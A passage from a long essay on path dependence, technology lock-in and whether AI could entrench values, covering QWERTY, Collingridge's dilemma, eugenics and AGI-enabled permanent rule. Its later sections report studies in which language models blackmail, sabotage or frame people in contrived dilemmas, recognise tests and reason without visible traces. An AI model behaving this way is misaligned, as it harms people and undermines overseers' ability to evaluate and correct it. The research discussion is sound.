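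The researchers reasoned that if the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes they could examine.

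Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Some alternative measures showed no clear shift in trend at one of the version changes. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates pointed towards less diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

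A new version also differs from the old one in more than its training data. It may be better at some tasks or refuse different requests, which would change what people ask it. The GPT-4 data has a four-month gap, and the mix of users may have changed over the year. Above all, the concepts in someone's messages show what they want to discuss or get help with. A student who asks about fewer religions this month has not necessarily become less tolerant of them. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and say they are not sure why diversity fell.

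They suggest that AI companies could run a better test by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot and following them for longer. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that changes the chatbot's replies. If such a study also measured users' values directly, it could show whether the small changes in these experiments fade or build up over several years. To detect a lasting cultural change, researchers would also have to follow people who don't use chatbots, such as users' young children, and see whether their values shift in the same direction as the users'.

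## Why established technologies and values are hard to reverse

A change in values would do limited harm if people could undo it whenever they came to regret it. Economists and historians have mostly studied an easier version of this problem: how a society gets stuck with a machine or a standard. They call an outcome path dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently.

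### Increasing returns

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers learn to improve them or because users need to coordinate with one another. Economists call this increasing returns. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show that increasing returns can leave a whole market stuck with one technology more or less by chance.

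Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. A buyer who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 + n(A) from A and 8 + n(B) from B, where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier buyers of each. A buyer who prefers B gets 8 + n(A) from A and 10 + n(B) from B. Each buyer chooses the technology that offers the larger benefit when they arrive.

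At first people buy whichever they prefer. Once B leads by more than 2, even those who prefer A do better with B, so everyone buys B and its lead keeps growing.

| B's lead over A | Gain from choosing B for those who prefer A | Gain from choosing B for those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 103 | 101 | 105 |

With these numbers, the market locks in after nine buyers on average. One time in four, it locks in after only three because they all share a taste. If each earlier buyer adds 0.1 instead of 1, as in Puffert's version in *Path Dependence*, the lead has to exceed 20 buyers, and lock-in takes about 440 buyers on average. Nobody can predict the winner from people's tastes, because they are evenly split.

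The table also shows why small policies stop working. When B's lead has just reached 3, a subsidy slightly above 1 would get people who prefer A to choose it again. After another hundred buyers, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

Neither technology is better overall in this version. In another, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and 19 to someone who follows 90 others, while B is worth 4 and 31 in the same positions. The first user chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next, and so on. Once 90 people have chosen A, the next person would get 19 from A and only 4 from B, although she would have got 31 from B if the others had all chosen it.

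The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that somebody could make money by preventing an established technology, A, from shutting out a better one, B. A firm that owns B can sell it below cost at first and raise the price once B has become valuable. If no such scheme would be profitable, switching probably costs more than it is worth, so staying with A is efficient. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better. The objection is also weaker for ways of life than for products. Nobody owns walking or conversation, so no firm can offer them at a loss today and recover the money from a later generation.

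### QWERTY and the coal wagons

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal bars that struck the paper kept jamming. By the early 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were already selling typewriters without these bars. In the late 1880s, teachers developed touch typing and taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so by the mid-1890s other manufacturers were adopting QWERTY.

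David thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. He cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout, patented in the 1930s, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. According to Puffert, it showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious, and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis did not refute David's account of how touch typing spread QWERTY, but an advantage of a few per cent would hardly repay the cost of retraining everyone.

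QWERTY may also have been an excellent design for its day. Typewriters jammed when two neighbouring type bars rose in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often someone typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1890s Remington would have risked a jam. A risky pair of letters would have come up about once in 860 words with QWERTY, compared with once in 27 for Dvorak and once in 14 for an alphabetical layout. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on merit, not by accident. Since the layout has outlasted the bars that jammed, it is good evidence that a standard can outlive its purpose, but not that this does much harm.

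British coal wagons are an example of an established technology that was expensive to keep. Collieries and other private owners kept small, badly maintained wagons in use until the middle of the twentieth century, and the law required the railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to pay heavy compensation. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. No railway could get most of that saving until a large share of the old wagons had gone, and they disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, though Scott found few who benefited.

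### Momentum and radical monopoly

Large systems also gain supporters as they grow. The historian Thomas Hughes called the result technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but a mature one is harder to change because engineers, investors, regulators and customers have arranged their affairs around it. Mature systems also take over parts of their surroundings. *Momentum*, an essay on the idea, gives the example of power networks that spread across continents because demand peaks at different hours in different places.

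Hughes did not think this made people helpless. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, he describes how British towns held off large electricity systems for many years because they valued their local governments. Their resistance was temporary, since Parliament created a national body in 1926 to build a grid. Hughes also speaks of a burden of technological history, meaning that people live with equipment that others designed for different aims. Americans, for example, were still driving cars suited to the cheap fuel of the 1930s long after fuel had stopped being cheap.

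In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described how a technology can remove the alternatives to it. He called this a radical monopoly, meaning the dominance of a type of product rather than a brand. If one company made every car, people who disliked the company could still walk. But when everyone drives, workplaces and shops move too far apart for walking, so people need a car, whichever company makes it.

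Arthur's basic model leaves out the possibility that adopting one technology makes its rival worse. In the model, someone who sticks with A gets 10 + n(A), where n(A) is the number of people who have chosen A. This doesn't depend on how many choose B, so they miss an improvement but lose nothing they already had. Suppose instead that each user of B also reduces the payoff from A by 1. If ten people have chosen B and nobody has chosen A, the next person who prefers A gets 0 from it rather than 10. People may then adopt B even if they don't prefer it, because A no longer gives them what it once did.

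Illich also argued that the car's benefits were partly an illusion. He calculated that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the time he worked to pay for it, to travel 7,500 miles, an average of less than five miles an hour. The calculation is one-sided because it leaves out the value of a better job or a hospital that the man could not have reached on foot.

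### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the politics of technology, explained why it is hard to act before a technology gains momentum. While a technology is new, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as he put it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

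Some technologies are harder to reverse than others. Collingridge's warning signs were long construction times, very large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so the forecast comes true, and the planners never learn whether people would have been content with less.

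Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that, in the decades after Collingridge described his dilemma, rich democracies controlled harmful technologies much better than a strict reading of it would predict. One reason is that new technologies often do damage in familiar ways. A factory may use a new process, but chemists already know what sulphur does when it burns. Regulators have also managed some risks that they understood poorly, such as those of nuclear power and aviation, by requiring several layers of protection in a small number of well-run organisations. But a safe power station can still be hard to change or replace, so Parson's evidence answers only part of Collingridge's complaint about nuclear power, which was one of his leading cases.

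Parson finds that technologies have been hardest to control when scientists discover a new kind of harm, when the technology is so vaguely defined that a rule would miss its target, and when the harm depends on how people respond, as with the effect of smartphones on teenagers' social lives. Regulators can measure what comes out of a chimney, but controlling what people do with their phones would require watching millions of users and restricting choices that many consider private. Techno-moral change works almost entirely through people's responses, so past success with pollution is weak evidence of how well governments would handle it.

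### What is different about values

A change in values is harder to reverse than the adoption of a bad machine. People who want to get rid of the machine can usually say what is wrong with it, but the people who would have to object to the new values already hold them. For example, patients who have never known an unhurried appointment may not think to ask for one.

In 1995, Daniel Pauly suggested that something similar happens in fisheries science, where each generation of scientists takes the stocks it first saw as normal and so overlooks earlier declines. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers of three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Researchers can also trace declines in fish through sources such as catch records and old photographs, but hardly anyone keeps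 records of how long friends used to talk without looking at a screen.

Regretting a change is also not enough to reverse it if nobody knows how to do things the old way. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They hunted without them for decades, although both would have been very useful, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them again. Neither a rival technology nor a change in values caused this loss, but it shows how quickly a small community can lose a skill that everybody wants.

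An individual can lose skills much faster. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study compared different patients and did not assign them at random, so the AI may not explain the whole fall. If it explains even half, a hospital that wanted to stop using the software would have to retrain its staff first.

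These are reasons to expect values to be harder to reverse than machines, but reversal is still possible, since values have changed more than once. Children often reject what their parents taught them, and the World Values Survey found large differences between generations raised in the same countries. A generation can't choose an alternative it has never met in any form, but in most large societies somebody still remembers, practises or has written about the old way.

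### Products, infrastructures and values

Some of the most successful reversals involved a single ingredient, such as the lead in petrol. Oil and car companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead stopped engines knocking. For decades, most of what officials believed about its safety came from one scientist, Robert Kehoe, whose threshold for safe exposure was wrong. Genus and Stirling named the problem of a few experts dominating a field after him. The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, and blood lead levels in young American children have since fallen by more than 90 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

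Governments acted much faster on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 how chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Parson finds this new kind of harm hard to control, yet governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Few companies made them, and substitutes turned out to be affordable.

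Neither reversal required people to change what they wanted, since drivers kept their cars and families kept their refrigerators. Both could also rely on a fear of illness that nearly everyone shared, as the campaign against smoking did.

Infrastructure is harder to reverse because many people have to change together. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Sweden switched from left to right in September 1967, although 83 per cent of voters had wanted to stay on the left in a referendum twelve years earlier. Offering individual drivers a small payment to switch would only have caused crashes, but parliament could set a date for everybody. British coal wagons likewise disappeared once a single owner could replace them.

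The Netherlands partly reversed its shift to a way of life centred on the car. Cycling fell steeply in the 1950s and 1960s as people bought cars and planners made room for them. After more than 400 children died on the roads in 1971, parents and cyclists protested, and the 1973 oil crisis strengthened their case. Cities began to slow traffic and build cycle paths, and the Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. They also own more cars than they did in 1971, so the priorities on many streets have changed, but the streets have not returned to how they were before cars became common. The change was easier because many Dutch people had never stopped cycling.

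Eugenics was a technical aim that a society applied to people and later abandoned. In the early twentieth century many respected scientists and reformers wanted to improve the human stock as breeders improve cattle. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one. More than thirty states passed such laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. By the 1970s most of the programmes had ended and few people would defend eugenics in public.

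The judges and doctors had grown up in a culture that admired eugenics, but their values did not make reversal impossible. Reversal still took half a century, and it required both the Nazi crimes that discredited eugenics and critics who had never accepted it. The Catholic Church was one of the strongest of these critics. The only judge to dissent in 1927 was a Catholic, though he gave no reasons.

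### Refusing a technology early

The Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people in North America, have refused many technologies over more than a century, but they do not reject machines as such. Each local congregation has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year, and judges a device mainly by whether it would weaken the community. Most congregations forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. About 1910, the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, told members who had installed telephones to remove them from their homes because they disliked how the telephone affected visiting and gossip. Many families later compromised by sharing one in a shed at the end of the lane.

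The Amish habit of regularly reviewing technology is very close to what Collingridge wanted, but it relies on unusual conditions. Young people decide as adults whether to join, and those who dislike the rules can leave, so those who remain mostly agree. The US Supreme Court lets Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The United States also protects the Amish from foreign enemies, much as the sea protected Tokugawa Japan. A country could copy the habit of regular review more easily than the protection.

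In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of AI systems that generate text and images. According to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026), New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Pupils can still use chatbots at home, so the bans may change less than they appear to. But most teachers still remember how to teach writing without AI, and the work of pupils under the bans can be compared with that of pupils elsewhere. The districts can also easily drop the bans if they prove to be a mistake.

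Voters were even more hostile to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

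The votes are good evidence that ordinary people can still overrule a powerful industry when the harms are local and easy to see, but they are not much evidence about values. A company that loses in one town can build in another, and residents who object to a noisy building next door may still use a chatbot every day. Nobody has yet held a vote on whether a town should get its advice, news or companionship from machines, and it is hard to imagine what specific measure people would vote on.

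### Which remedies keep change possible

Most proposals for governing technology aim to make better choices at the start. The Collingridge dilemma implies that some of those choices will be wrong anyway, so a good proposal should also let people change course later.

In value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s, engineers work out whom a system will affect and what those people care about, study how they use it, and adjust the design accordingly. Friedman's group applied the method to web browsers, for example, looking for ways to let users see and refuse cookies, the small files that websites use to track them. This gives people a choice they would not otherwise have. But the designers work from the values people hold when they are asked. If the system then changes those values, everyone may say they are satisfied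 when the designers interview them again.

The Consilience Project proposes "axiological design" to address this gap. Designers would try to foresee how a product will change what its users value, and take responsibility for that as they do for physical safety. The aim is sensible, but it requires knowledge that Collingridge said people lack at the start. The inventors of the bathroom scale probably could not have predicted how it would change people's idea of health. The proposal would be more useful if companies also had to study long-term users and could withdraw or alter a product in response. It also leaves open who decides which changes in values are acceptable, and companies have an obvious interest in the answer.

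Technology assessment asks independent experts to anticipate a technology's effects. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped the funding. Parson concludes that technology and environmental assessments have rarely guided decisions as intended, and have often drifted towards easier questions or become paperwork. Genus and Stirling similarly complain that public consultation often happens after the important commitments have been made. Collingridge wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as a technology was in use. That would particularly help in tracking values, because slow changes show up only when someone asks the same questions for decades.

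A moratorium keeps every option open while it lasts. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. From 2014 to 2017, the United States stopped funding research that could make certain dangerous viruses spread more easily. Parson thinks such pauses are practical because research depends on a few public funders and small communities of scientists who know one another. He admits the good outcomes may have been luck. A pause is much harder to keep up once companies and rival states expect to profit, and it achieves little unless people use the time to learn something.

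Parson would let regulators act earlier and on weaker evidence, as long as they could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. He accepts that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts. Collingridge would have worried about that, because he thought experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that paid them. If the danger is that technical criteria override other aims, giving technical specialists more authority could make it worse.

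Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct, even if they are less efficient. Suppose one large system costs 30 less than several small ones, but undoing it would cost 200, compared with 20 for the small ones. The small systems are the better choice if the chance of a serious mistake is more than 30/180, or about 17 per cent.

This assumes that people would notice the mistake. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it, the small systems are worth their extra cost only when the chance of a mistake is above 33 per cent. Flexibility is therefore worth less to a society that is losing its ability to notice mistakes, and such a society will tend to spend less on it.

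It may help to pay for some people to keep doing things the old way. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI on certain days, and a school system could keep some classrooms free of it. This would look inefficient on ordinary measures, but it would preserve the skills and give others something to compare their lives with, much as the Baffin Island Inuit could still show their neighbours how to build a kayak.

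## Whether advanced AI could make a set of values permanent

No society has yet made its values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it, and American eugenics fell into public disgrace about fifty years after the Supreme Court approved it. On this record, if technology came to dominate a society's values, the society would probably change them eventually.

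Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that the historical record may be a poor guide, because AGI would make it possible to remove each of the causes that have unsettled governments and values in the past.

| What has unsettled values | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|
| Death | AI systems do not age, and better medicine might stop people ageing |
| Imperfect teaching of the young | Designers could choose the values of new AI systems |
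| Rebellion | AI soldiers and officials could replace the human supporters who might desert a ruler |
| Rivals | A single power or a world government would have none |
| New inventions | People might eventually discover nearly everything useful, or a government might halt research |

Removing only one of these causes might change little. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that if nobody aged, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age would end their rule.

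### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors, and after it happens they are very unlikely to adopt values outside the much smaller set that remains. The lock-in need not last for ever, but Finnveden and colleagues are interested in cases that last at least millions of years.

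Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it is often unclear what counts as possible. If a government consisted of AI officials who could repeal any law but did not want to, change would be possible in one sense but would not happen.

They admit that their definition covers both a dictator's rash decree and a society that has thought about its values for centuries, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Calling something locked in therefore doesn't settle whether it is bad.

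### How an institution could keep its values

*AGI and Lock-in* centres on an institution, such as a government, in which AI systems do all the work it needs to survive. To keep its values, the institution would have to preserve a statement of them, prevent its AI systems from drifting away from them, and stop anyone else from disrupting it.

Writing preserves values badly because it leaves so much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI system could spend a long time learning what a society's founders meant, discuss difficult cases with them, and answer questions about new cases long after their deaths.

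Storing such a system accurately is fairly easy. Suppose that each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong in any year, and that the institution restores the file every year from the majority version. With three copies, the majority version will have that digit wrong about once every 3,400 years, and with nine copies, about once every 82 million years. This assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

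Preventing drift is harder, because an AI system has to keep learning about the world and what it learns might change its values. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders and check whether they agree. Copies that had learned little since the start could supervise those that had worked for years. A cautious institution could forbid any argument that kept confusing the systems. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might survive if the institution prevented progress in philosophy.

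For the last task, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, but AI systems could run on nuclear power. Human opponents would be easy to watch. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost less than $900. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone. It might only need to control the most destructive weapons and stop people leaving to found rival civilisations in space.

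They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and the argument about drift less certain. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if necessary.

These claims are only about what would be feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say they are not arguing that anyone will build such an institution, and they accept that hardly anyone may want one whose goal they could not change later.

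### MacAskill's further mechanisms

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how likely lasting effects are and adds several ways they could come about. One is that rulers might never die. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

People might also design their successors. A dictator could create a population that sincerely approved of him, so he would not need to spy on it. Even in a free society, values could stop changing if parents and companies gave every new mind the prevailing morality, because new generations have driven much of the past change in values.

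MacAskill also expects that people will be able to alter their own beliefs. A religious believer might choose to make his faith immune to evidence, along with his wish to keep it that way. Others might do the same under social pressure, to prove their loyalty to a party or a cause.

The last mechanism doesn't require a dominant power. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever settled a star system first might hold it for good. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun gives off in a minute. A short race could therefore decide who held most of the resources people could ever reach.

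MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future will be, seeing the first result would remove a third of the variance. The same figure would result from a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely, if it otherwise settles nothing. MacAskill offers the estimate as his own view and shows no calculation.

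### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers who wanted permanent power would not need a perfect method at first. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If they can always extend their rule before the current period ends, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

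Whether such a process lasts for ever depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. Suppose that the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each. They have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and will still lose power eventually. But if the 10 per cent risk of failure halves with every period, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

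Dynasties have always tried to extend their rule, but none has made it permanent. MacAskill argues that AGI would give rulers new ways to reduce the risk of losing power. It would also give them reasons to start using those methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Governments might introduce mass surveillance to get through such a period safely, and then find it useful to keep.

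The process of making values permanent could also start before AGI exists. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have started it. Their liberal values have lasted in some form for more than two centuries, and if the United States leads in AI, it might build them into institutions that last far longer.

### Values that settle without anyone choosing them

In a deliberate lock-in, somebody decides which values to keep. Those values could be democratic or religious, so technology might enforce a society's values permanently without technical aims dominating them. A ruler who regretted the decision might still be able to reverse it.

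Ellul and Winner feared something closer to an outcome nobody chose. Competition could make it ruinous for any one country to put other aims before power, while increasing returns made the established systems ever harder to leave. In gradual disempowerment, people would also lose the influence they needed to change course, and there might be no ruler to persuade or overthrow.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how values could also settle by default. In their scenario, people have made all the major inventions, no longer die of old age, and can easily give AI any goal, and AI serves every goal equally well. Whatever values people happened to hold at that point might then last, because no new technology would upset the existing order, no new generation would replace the old one, and no set of values would have much advantage over another.

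The last condition would weaken the link Morris draws between competition and values, since AI that worked equally well for a monastery and an arms manufacturer would give neither an advantage in skill. But a society that spent half its output on festivals would still grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything, so competition would keep favouring people willing to put growth first.

AI systems can already inherit traits that nobody chose. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an older "teacher" model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two unwanted habits of Google's Gemini largely to its teacher: confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of training examples, deleting the examples did not remove the habits, but replacing the answers with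 a different teacher's did. This fix was possible only because developers had another teacher without the same habits.

The loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled, in which people and AI keep confirming each other's beliefs, could also make values permanent without anyone intending it. Most people's reluctance to bind their descendants therefore offers less protection than it might seem to.

### Whether developers can give AI stable values

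The argument that an institution could deliberately lock in its values assumes that people can build AI that reliably holds the values they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need to solve only an easy version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a power without rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check it. They expect that if developers deployed advanced AI without solving the problem, AI systems with unintended values would probably end up in control.

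Developers already write down the values they want an AI system to have. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and behaviour it intends them to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations. It gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

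The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent of cases. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well as the largest set of such examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through a further round of training.

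OpenAI found something similar when it rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training didn't cover, and kept the improvement under adversarial pressure.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked on the dilemmas they studied, but the results depended heavily on details. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the model answers to fit the constitution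 better, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The models also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Earlier training can also affect which values a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual training on good behaviour. Models that read different documents could end up with different values, even when their later training was identical. This gives designers more control, but it also means that examples of good conduct don't determine a model's values on their own.

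None of these experiments shows whether values would last for a century. An institution that kept restarting its original AI might not need the AI's values to survive a century of learning, but it would need the AI to apply the rules as the founders intended. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that current models often fail to apply rules consistently. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 evaluated an answer that encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. Given only a rule against regulated advice, it judged that the answer broke the rule, but it found no violation when the same rule was part of a larger set. The models were nearly always more lenient with the larger set, and became less consistent as the set grew.

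A majority vote among copies of the same model would not correct this, because they would tend to make the same mistake. Clearer rules and further training made the models more consistent. But an institution whose AI misread its constitution could still be very stable, in which case the misreading would become permanent too.

Founders would also need a way to check an AI's values before relying on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and warns that newer models are better at spotting artificial tests. Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises the test, even though this does not always make it behave better. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful.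 Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers are making progress in understanding how AI models work internally. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates from preliminary checks that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting their positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but thinks some of the excitement about it is excessive. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still be far from being able to predict how a model would judge a case that nobody has imagined.

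Present methods therefore fall well short of what founders would need to fix their own values permanently. This makes a deliberate lock-in unlikely to go as planned any time soon, but it is less reassuring about values that become fixed by accident.

### Moral convergence, rival powers and good stability

Careful thought might lead every society to much the same values, whatever values it started with. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that an institution that kept thinking about ethics could not then preserve just any values. But an institution could still do so by refusing to think about ethics. MacAskill notes that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. So even if there are moral truths, rulers might be able to delay their discovery for a very long time, much as Korsgaard suspects kings and landlords did.

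Another objection is that no single power may ever dominate the world. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI could make growth accelerate and turn a small lead into a large one. If that doesn't happen, he thinks strong defences or treaties enforced by AI could still preserve the values of several powers. But the advantages that castles and trenches gave defenders were temporary, and several entrenched powers would leave more variety than one. People could also compare their lives with those in other countries. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier.

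Finnveden and colleagues reply that even a small yearly chance of entering a stable state grows large over time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the total chance is 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99 per cent over five thousand. This assumes the yearly chance stays the same, but people could try to reduce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group controls advanced AI.

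Some stability is also worth having. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, and few people regard this as a catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such institutions might even be necessary to stop somebody else from locking in worse values.

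However, such an institution would use much the same tools as a dictatorship. An AI system that protected elections from a coup could also keep a bad law in force by stopping a revolution. The founders could require voters to renew the AI's powers every twenty years, much as Amish congregations regularly reaffirm their rules. But whoever controlled the AI could ignore a vote to end those powers, so the founders would also have to divide control of it among groups that could stop one another.

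## When a change in values counts as a loss

Locking in a set of values would be a disaster only if they were the wrong values. Similarly, a technology that changes a society's values does harm only if the new ones are worse. People who hold the old values will usually condemn the change, and people who hold the new ones may well approve. Anyone who calls the change a risk therefore needs a standard for judging it, and can't just assume the old values were right.

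In *As Innovations Drive Economic Growth, Do They also Raise Well-Being?*, the economists Binder and Witt illustrate the problem with a case from the philosopher Jon Elster. Suppose people before the Industrial Revolution preferred their own way of life to an industrial one, and people after it preferred the industrial one. The invented scores below show how satisfied each group would be with each way of life.

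| | Life before industry | Life with industry |
|---|---|---|
| People before the Industrial Revolution | 8 | 6 |
| People after it | 3 | 7 |

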